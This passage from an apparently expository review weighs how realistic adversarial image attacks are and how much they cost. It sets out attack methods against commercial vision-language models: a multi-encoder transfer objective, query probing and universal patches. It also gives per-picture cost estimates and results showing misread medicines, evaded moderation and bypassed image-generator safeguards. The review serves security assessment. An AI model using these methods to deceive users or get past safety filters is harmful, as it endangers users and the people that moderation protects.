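| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% of participants did not answer. Just over half of all participants described systems that allow fewer than 100 queries, if any, which rules out nine of the 11 attacks. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to be too generous to the attacker. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks from the middle rows, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more. In the last three rows combined, 24.1% of systems, or about 30% of those with an answer, allow enough queries for at least ten of the 11 attacks.

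A transfer attack avoids most of this difficulty, since the attacker may need to submit only the finished image. Grosse and colleagues ask for more research on transfer attacks for this reason. They also advise against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because a company can change them at any time.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also objects to researchers' usual assumption that attackers have direct and unrestricted access to a model, separated from the product around it. This assumption shapes the defences researchers build. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source robustness toolbox either filter a model's inputs or try to improve its performance on adversarial ones. The paper argues for using traditional security techniques as well.

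### The record of incidents

In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether researchers had any real attacks yet. Carlini scored published work on whether it had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, and several examples failed on the last two. Carlini had led the 2019 guidelines for worst-case testing but now urged colleagues to attack systems such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Someone attacking a content filter can make only a few queries and doesn't know the network's architecture or how the system preprocesses images. Carlini expected these obstacles to expose limits in existing methods that benchmarks had hidden.

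Reports of real attacks remain scarce. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, many of which happened because an organisation had not followed ordinary security practice. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that observers generally regard known failures of vision systems in road vehicles as accidents.

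*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks. Several were demonstrations by researchers. One was a crime in which fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfake software to pass a government face check, then obtained $77 million through false tax invoices. They impersonated real people and needed no perturbation. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better defence than a robust model.

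Raff and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Cylance, an antivirus product. Outsiders found that it classified malicious files as harmless if the files contained text from its list of trusted software. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, and Raff's team judged robust machine learning to be one of the few workable defences. Image models that run on customers' own devices are exposed in the same way.

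Raff and colleagues still advise most companies against robust training, because the lost accuracy outweighs the benefit when attacks are rare. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, they put the acceptable loss of accuracy at 0.95 percentage points if all errors are equally harmful. The average loss that Bunzel found on ImageNet is about nine times that limit.

### Whether missing reports mean missing attacks

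Defenders of worst-case testing reply that computed attacks are hard for anyone to detect. A successful one leaves an ordinary-looking picture and a wrong label, which engineers may record as a normal mistake. Companies also disclose little. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* points out that published reports usually omit the details about the company and its AI system that investigators would need to work out the attackers' motives. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves call for better forensic methods and acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

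The stakes may also have been too low so far for attackers to bother with adversarial perturbations. A phisher who succeeds with a blurred logo has no reason to compute one, but that could change once engineers block the simple edits. Raff and colleagues accept this, and they expect adversarial attacks eventually to become the easiest route against companies that improve only their ordinary security and accuracy. For governments, banks and suppliers whose models many other companies use, they recommend assessing the risk now and making the most exposed models robust. The skill these attacks require is also falling, as language-model agents showed in 2025 by breaking published defences.

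This reply refutes the claim that a nearly empty incident database proves a product is safe, but it doesn't show that computed attacks are common. Blurring a logo still takes less work than building a surrogate model, whether or not anyone detects the result, so a tester with limited time has good reason to begin with simple edits. Computed attacks are also worth testing where outsiders can obtain the model, or where a single success would gain an attacker a great deal.

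### When an invisible change helps

Invisibility also matters wherever a person will see the image. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, which reports two studies with 470 participants. Half judged genuine pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged genuine pages mixed with phishing pages altered to evade a detector, including real examples from the collection of Apruzzese and colleagues.

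People recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages, so the attackers' crude edits probably lost them some victims. But Yuan and colleagues also made four kinds of visible edit themselves, and three of them deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. Added typing errors helped participants recognise a page as phishing, but they tended to overlook a replaced background. Participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people are in everyday use.

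Whether a person's presence helps the attacker also depends on what that person checks. The bank teller in the cheque example sees both the image and the amount, so if the change is invisible, the teller will notice that the machine misread the cheque. An invisible change helps the attacker when people would distrust a visibly altered picture but accept a model's answer about one that looks normal. For example, an attacker might publish an altered photograph, knowing that readers will ask a vision-language model what it shows. Few products worked like this in 2018, when Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case for invisible changes. Zhang and colleagues have since misled commercial vision-language models.

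Even then, readers seldom have the original photograph to compare, so the altered one only has to look unsuspicious. That permits many changes far larger than 8/255, such as a different crop, a colour filter or a plausible object in the background. This is a good reason to test changes that people overlook, but it does not justify any particular pixel budget.

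## The case for using perturbations to check what a model has learned

Some researchers recommend testing a model with perturbations even when it probably has no attackers, as with a tool that sorts holiday photographs. If a perturbation changes the label, it can expose a cue that the model relies on and people do not use. Accuracy on a test set rarely reveals such cues, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cues. The model may fail on customers' pictures that lack those cues.

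### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Many researchers used to regard adversarial examples as side effects of high-dimensional inputs or of chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that networks learn patterns that really do predict the category but that a small perturbation can reverse. In their terms, a feature is any number f(x) that a model can compute from an image. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

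E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a faint texture has an average of 0.3 and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. Its worst-case average is −0.2, so the attacker can turn a helpful cue into a misleading one. Ordinary training uses such a texture as readily as the shape of an ear, because both reduce the error on clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn from these fragile features alone by building a data set in which almost no other features matched the labels.

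1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training image a new class. In one version the class was random. In the other, every image moved to the next class in the list, so that dogs became "frog" and frogs became "horse".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD on each image until the network assigned it to the new class. They limited the perturbation's overall length to 0.5, which is about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value if all 3,072 values change equally.
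4. They saved the altered image with the new class as its label. To a person, the result was a set of nearly unchanged pictures with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

They repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs of nine groups of animals. The new networks had the following accuracy on clean test images.

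| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version is the stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. A network that learned from the visible animals would have classified clean dogs as frogs and got almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs. With random labels, the network could instead have learned from faint traces of the new class's robust features, which a perturbation can add. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that these traces account for only a small amount of accuracy.

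In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% robust accuracy at the same limit of 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% for one trained on the originals. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, which would also help to explain transfer attacks, since separately trained networks can learn the same fragile patterns.

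Some adversarial perturbations don't use a predictive pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer between models, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify well. A tester therefore can't tell from a changed label whether the model relies on a predictive pattern or has an arbitrary weak spot.

A classifier that uses a pattern people cannot see is not necessarily making a mistake, either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on these results, suggests that people may miss the patterns only because human eyesight is less acute. For a developer, the practical issue is whether the pattern will still be there in the images the product receives. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where such a detail changed by accident.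 One network was 57% accurate on a set of very noisy photographs but only 10% accurate on the same set saved as compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

Fine detail can also mislead a model on unmodified photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On 4.3% of them, only the adversarially trained network was right. When the researchers filtered the finest detail out of those photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some of that improvement would probably follow any small change, because the researchers had selected photographs that this network got wrong. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but a similar number joined it. A developer who corrects such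 failures one image at a time may therefore make little progress.

### What errors in random noise imply

Ford and colleagues connected adversarial examples with a more familiar weakness, errors on noisy images. They first consider a model whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. They take a clean image at distance d from that boundary and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's n values.

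Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, since the rest runs parallel. That part has a standard deviation of σ, however large n is. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d:

μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ), and therefore d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away.

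The noise as a whole reaches much further. Each of its n entries has an average square of σ², so its typical length is √(nσ²) = σ√n. For an image with 150,528 values, this is about 388σ, and

388σ / 2.33σ ≈ 167.

The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. Ford and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1, where the nearest error is 0.23 away and the noise has length 5.54, a ratio of about 24. Reducing the error rate does not help much. At one error in a million, the nearest error is still only 4.75σ away, which in the larger image is about 82 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The linear explanation of adversarial examples has the same √n factor, but this calculation starts from a measurable error rate.

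Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, the formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

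A weaker result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far most points in a bell-shaped distribution can be from a region of given probability.

On this account, we should expect a model that sometimes fails in noise to have nearby adversarial examples, and even a developer who faces no attackers has a reason to care about both. There are exceptions to this relation. For example, the robust digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations but coped no better with noise. Testers can also use this relation as a simple check on defences, because several that only appeared to stop attacks brought no improvement in noise.

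### Whether people respond to the same cues

The argument for diagnostic tests assumes that the perturbation makes no difference to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 38 participants. Participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks with an added blur that imitates the eye. The perturbation budget was 32/255, which is large enough to see.

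Perturbations can make a picture harder to recognise simply by obscuring it, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people photographs with the same perturbation upside down. The upside-down perturbations hardly ever changed a network's answer. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the upside-down controls. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had perturbed its picture towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance.

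So the perturbations contained some information about the target class that people pick up at a glance. The experiment does not show that the same images would mislead people in everyday life. Elsayed and colleagues write that viewers without a time limit generally still saw the original object.

In a follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose, for instance, the more cat-like. In one experiment at 2/255, their choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. The choices of a network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations matched on 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable, but the network's departure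 from chance was about 18 times as large. When people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16/255.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled images. Most of their eight experiments used conspicuous patterns, including abstract shapes that a network had confidently labelled as objects. In the first experiment, participants picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. They concluded that human intuition is a good guide to machine errors, though they doubted that people could do the same with invisible perturbations.

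That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that agreement fell to about 10% when people chose from 48 labels, where chance is 2%. They then ran an experiment with four labels that all suited the picture's obvious features. A glowing orange curve, for example, came with "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People can often rule out labels that do not fit a visible pattern, but this is much less than recognising the same object in the image as the network does.

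*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations computed on robust networks, unlike those computed on ordinary ones, can strongly change which object people see. An image altered in this way is no longer an adversarial example. Testers can avoid counting such images as adversarial by showing a sample to people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for geometric masks that mislead models, and six participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. The check used only 25 images per level, from ten easily distinguished classes.

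### Whether robustness predicts everyday reliability

The main objection to this use of perturbations is that everyday changes rarely resemble them. A delivery robot in a new city will encounter different buildings, lighting and viewing angles, all of which change the pixels more than a perturbation is allowed to. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of the field, points out more generally that the distances used to compute attacks do not match how images naturally vary.

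Studies from 2020 to 2022 mostly support the objection. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models' performance on artificially changed images with their effective robustness to natural changes, which is their accuracy on the changed images beyond what their accuracy on clean images would predict. The two were largely uncorrelated. For attacks, the main exception was a test of whether models stay accurate across similar video frames. Among adversarially trained models, those that resisted attacks better also did better on this test.

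*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training can do harm. Adversarially trained models lost more accuracy on ObjectNet, whose photographs break the usual associations between objects and their surroundings, than their lower accuracy on clean images explained. They had no extra loss on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The paper attributes the difference to the models' greater reliance on misleading associations, so training a model to ignore one unreliable cue may make it depend more on another.

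There is also evidence for a link. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that models with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on corrupted images and on pictures from other sources. Many of these models were also better on clean images, which may explain part of the correlation. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and blur but reduced it on those with fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, their adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a wider range of methods for making models more reliable. Gains on artificial tests sometimes carried over to real changes in texture and fine image detail, but not to changes such as geographic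 location, and no method helped consistently.

Two papers from late 2026 update the comparison. In *Natural Jammers*, the robust network correctly classified 4.3% of photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, a real benefit even without an attacker. But the ordinary network correctly classified another 10.0% that the robust network got wrong. When the perturbation limit during training was three times as large, these figures were 3.6% and 16.9%, so stronger robust training gained fewer correct classifications and lost more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four robust classifiers on images designed to make pairs of other models disagree. The classifiers predicted the answers of 60 participants better than chance, but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. Another 17 robust models also predicted less well than the majority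 answer.

These results support using robust accuracy to predict how a model handles noise, blur and small differences between video frames, but not how it will handle a new place or an unfamiliar background. They do not undermine the narrower diagnostic claim that a changed label reveals a dependence on something people ignore. However, a computed perturbation alters thousands of values at once, which makes it hard to tell what that something is. Replacing the background or adding a logo, which can alter the output of some moderation models, changes one known thing. A developer with no attackers to worry about will usually learn more from edits like these, and from photographs taken where the product will be used, than from a robustness score.

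## What imperceptible attacks on online services cost and how often they work

Many image models run on a company's own servers, where an outsider can upload a picture and read the answer but cannot compute a gradient. Researchers disagree about how much this protects the service. Invisible attacks on closed services belong in routine tests if they take few resources and usually work. Otherwise, testers can leave them to specialists and spend their time on simple edits. Several teams measured success rates in 2026, mostly on vision-language models, and some also published the computing time or number of queries their attacks needed.

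### Transfer attacks

A vision-language model typically starts with an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, and another part of the model uses them to generate the answer. Companies often keep their encoders secret, but anyone can download others, including several versions of CLIP.

In the transfer attack that Zhang and colleagues used on commercial models, the attacker chooses two pictures. People will see the source picture, but the model should answer as if the user had uploaded the target picture. With x for the source, t for the target and f₁, f₂, … for the public encoders, the attacker solves

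maximise over δ  Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(t) )  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the source and (0, 1) for the target, so that their similarity is 0. If a perturbation moves the source's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the target is 0.8 and its similarity to the original embedding is 0.6. The encoder now places the picture closer to the target than to the original, although the pixels have hardly changed.

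The attacker searches for the perturbation with projected gradient descent, using the sum of similarities in place of the loss. At each step the attacker also changes the picture at random, for instance by cropping and resizing it, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP embeds pictures and captions in the same space.

Using several encoders at once makes the perturbation depend less on any one encoder's quirks. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested a refined version of this attack on six commercial models. Its average success rate was 81.4% with three encoders and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective on closed commercial models, and combined several surrogates with varied inputs to attack them.

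An attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably to other models, while those designed to make it misread a scene transfer well. They attribute this to similarities in how different encoders represent images.

### Query attacks

Query attacks work differently depending on what the service returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can make a small change to the image and keep it if the correct label's score falls. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and make it gradually more like the original, checking after each change that the label is still wrong.

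A query count may not reflect the human effort behind an attack, as the 2021 phishing contest showed. It also gives every query the same weight, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. When a security system flags a query as bad, it may slow the sender down or suspend the account, so a flagged query hurts the attacker more than an unflagged one. Existing label-only attacks sent many queries that such a system would flag. The paper's new attacks reduced that number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed far more queries in total.

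An attack that makes fewer queries can still have more of them flagged. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate a picture that the service flags from one that it accepts, with the border somewhere in between. An attacker who keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds the border in about ten queries, and the service flags roughly five of them. An attacker who starts from the accepted picture and moves one step at a time needs about 500 queries on average, but the service flags only the last.

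Attackers can also use a few queries to improve a transfer attack. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture with a grey square and recorded how the target model's answers changed. This took 121 queries, three for each of the square's 40 positions and one for the uncovered picture. They used the answers to find the regions that most affected the model's output, and concentrated the perturbation there. They still computed the perturbation on public encoders.

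Another version of the attack put the same 121 questions to Qwen3-VL, a model the attackers ran themselves, and sent nothing to the target until the picture was finished. This version succeeded on 93% of pictures with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version that queried the target succeeded on 97%, 85% and 70%. With only 100 pictures per model, differences of four to six points could easily be due to chance.

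### Universal perturbations

The attacks so far require a new calculation for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to many pictures. To find one, the attacker adds up the loss over a sample of images xᵢ:

maximise over δ  Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Once the attacker has a pattern designed to work on any picture, altering another picture takes one addition per pixel value. This would suit someone who posts thousands of pictures, but the pattern usually succeeds less often than one made for a single picture because it is not tailored to what each picture shows.

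*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes an attack that made a captioning model produce a chosen word in 94% to 96% of cases, an unusually high rate. The attack divides a picture into 577 squares and changes seven of them, about 1.2% of the area. Parekh computed the pattern on 20 photographs and tested it on others. With only three squares changed, success ranged from 80% for the word "bottle" to 14% for "bulbs". These results are weak evidence about closed services, because the attacker had the weights of the target, BLIP, a captioning model from 2022. The altered squares are also visible, because the attack sets no limit on the changes inside them.

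### What an attack costs

Published computing times and query counts, combined with prices, are enough for a rough estimate of what an attack costs. The estimates below use assumed prices of $0.50 an hour to rent a suitable graphics card, one cent per query and $1 per new account. Actual prices differ between providers and change often, but the estimates scale in direct proportion to them.

Nie and colleagues needed about 245 seconds per picture on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers. At the assumed rate of $0.50 per hour, that costs 3.4 cents. Across ten commercial models, 77.1% of attempts succeeded, which gives 4.4 cents per success. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps, compared with Nie's 300. If each step took as long, a picture would take 3.4 hours and cost $1.70. The true cost is probably lower, because each of Nie's steps processes ten cropped versions of the picture.

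Sending the target 121 extra queries per picture costs $1.21. For 100 pictures sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an attacker would pay $121 for six more successes, or about $20 each. Trying another picture costs a few cents, so an attacker who can choose among pictures has little reason to query the target first.

A pure query attack is the most expensive. In the comparison by Grosse and colleagues, most published query attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. A thousand queries cost $10. If the service flags half of them and closes an account after ten flags, the attacker also needs 50 accounts, which cost $50. If the attacker reduced the flagged queries by a factor of 7.3 while making the same number of queries, seven accounts would be enough, and the total would fall from $60 to $17.

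| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries per picture | Estimated cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Public encoders, one graphics card | None | $0.03 to $1.70 |
| Transfer with probing | The same, plus the target's answers | 121 | $1.21 plus computing |
| Query | The target's answers, many accounts | 1,000, half of them flagged | $60 |
| Universal | The target's weights or a close surrogate, sample pictures | None | Almost nothing after the first calculation |

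The costs in the table don't include labour. Nie and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker wouldn't have to write much, but Zhang and colleagues still chose suitable pairs of pictures by hand. Even so, the cost is unlikely to stop anyone from trying a transfer attack.

### Tests on six production models

Zhang and colleagues published the most varied tests of harm to users in May 2026. They computed perturbations on several public CLIP encoders, with 15,000 steps and a budget of 8/255 in most experiments. They tested these perturbations on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and used other versions of some of these models for particular tasks.

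In one experiment, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. In another, they perturbed photographs of ten public figures, each towards each of the other nine, and asked four models who was in the resulting 90 pictures. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were excluded from this experiment because they declined to identify people.

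| Model | Event called fake | Chosen wrong person named | Right person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

(For Gemini, the first column refers to Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview and the others to Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

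The percentages for the photographs of events make the comparison look more exact than it is. Each model gave 40 answers, but these were five answers for each of only eight pictures, and answers about the same picture tend to agree. The more robust finding is that seven of the eight pictures misled every model at least once in five attempts.

In the other experiment, success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Hiding a person's identity worked in at least 84% of cases, while making the model name a specific other person worked in at most 54%. The success rate for this second goal also varied with the pair of people. It was 48% when the model was meant to identify one woman as another, 52% for one man as another, and 23% for a man as a woman, although ten people are too few to say whether gender was the reason.

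A model's refusal to identify people does not show that its vision is robust. When Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of an article about an actor's death, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did name someone, but they named the wrong person in every attempt, even though the headline gave the actor's name. A web search may not correct the mistake, because an altered photograph of one public figure made Google's reverse image search return results about another.

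Some errors could injure people. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of an acne medicine that causes birth defects so that its embedding resembled that of a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models labelled it safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine. In a shopping test, all six models recommended the better of two watches until the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper one to resemble a luxury watch. All six then recommended the cheaper watch.

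The attacks also often bypassed content moderation. Two commercial detectors flagged ten explicit pictures with an average confidence above 98%, but flagged none of the 100 altered versions. Three image generators rejected all of the originals but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the type of target. Restrictions that protect women and public figures from unwanted edits blocked every unaltered picture, but only 19% and 14% of the altered ones, respectively.

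### Where the attack fails

Text in a picture makes the attack harder, probably because these models read text well. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Perturbing the whole screenshot worked, but the model still gave the right name when asked what the article said about the person. The medicine boxes, which carry large lettering, required a perturbation budget of 32/255, about 12.5% of each pixel value's range.

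A long answer can also alert the user that the model has misread the image. Grok recommended a pair of worn, unbranded shoes and described them as Nike Air Jordans, the shoes in the target picture. In another case, it gave a false warning about a common painkiller but named a different medicine. When instructed to answer in one sentence, it still gave the warning but left out the other medicine's name. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that models should explain what they see, so that users are more likely to notice a mismatch.

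Even perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave faint shapes that people may notice in a high-resolution picture. Some of these shapes resemble the target. In one test, the researchers optimised random noise to match a phrase about a celebrity smoking, and a smoking figure became visible. This supports their view that the perturbations encode features of the target that many encoders respond to, which would explain why they transfer.

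Some of the models could spot these traces. Zhang and colleagues showed three models an original and its altered version together. The models described them as two different people, but when asked which picture was manipulated, they chose the altered one because of its noise. A service could build a check on this ability, but this would be harder in practice because the service would not have the original for comparison and an attacker could try to make the noise less conspicuous.

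### Newer models and different budgets

Two later studies measured how often a model's description of an altered picture matched the target. Both took their source and target pictures from public collections instead of choosing pairs to suit a particular deception. The table shows the success rate of each study's strongest new attack.

| Study | Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
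| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | – | 52% | 77.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | Claude 4.6 | – | 40% | 81.6% |
| Nie and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 | – | 53% | 80.9% |
| Nie and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | – | 25% | 79.7% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% or less | 70% |

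At 16/255, most attempts succeeded on every model in the table. Far fewer succeeded at 8/255, and the attack rarely worked at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with public figures, where hardly any attacks at 4/255 made a model name the chosen person. But a small budget can be enough for an easier goal. At 4/255, they made most of the six models stop recommending a smartwatch that all six had preferred.

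Better methods account for part of the high rates. On the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested, a 2025 method using the same three encoders succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, less than half the rate of their own method. Previous methods matched only the final output of each encoder. Nie and colleagues found that several earlier layers also connect pictures with captions, and that some of them resemble the encoders of other models more closely than the final layer does. Their attack matches the target across all of these layers. A service that resisted the attacks of 2025 may therefore be vulnerable now, even if its model has not changed.

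The two studies report very different success rates for the 2025 method against Claude at 16/255. Nie and colleagues found that it succeeded in 42.8% of attempts on Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a rate of only 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap is surprising because Nie and colleagues defined success more strictly. A language model scored how closely the descriptions of the altered picture and the target agreed, from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues required a score above 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required only 0.3. The studies also used different numbers of pictures and different encoders. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot take a published rate as an estimate for a particular product.

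The success rate also depends heavily on the required score. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the success rate of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack from 97% to 45% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 11% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower threshold is still reasonable for judging a broad mistake. Three people who checked 300 answers without knowing the scores judged that 77.7% matched the target, close to the 79.3% counted by the automatic method. An attacker who needs the model to state one particular falsehood should expect a lower rate.

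Nie and colleagues also tested two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of reasoning. When the models were used to moderate unsafe pictures, the attack reduced the share that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Zhang's suggestion that models explain their answers could still be useful, because it relies on a person reading the explanation and not on the model correcting itself.

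### Detectors of AI-made images

Detectors of AI-made images look for traces left by image generators, many of them in the image's fine detail. Platforms resize and compress shared images, which can weaken both these traces and an attacker's perturbation. Tests on files that haven't been resized or compressed could therefore overstate the detector's accuracy or the attacker's success.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, included this processing in the attack. At each step they applied random resizing, compression and screenshot effects, and adjusted the perturbation to work on average across them. They limited changes to 16/255 and to a strip covering 22% of the picture's height, where memes often have text. Their CLIP-based detector mistook 5.5% of unaltered AI-made pictures for real ones. That share rose to 78% when they computed a separate perturbation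 for each picture, and to 34.5% with one universal perturbation.

The 78% figure needs confirmation. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 88.5% under the same attack, but in a test set with equal numbers of real and AI-made pictures, missing 78% of the AI-made ones would reduce accuracy to 61% at best. A second analysis of an attack on the same detector and strip, with confidence intervals, gives a rate of 35.6%. The researchers had trained the detectors themselves and had the weights, so neither figure describes a commercial detector.

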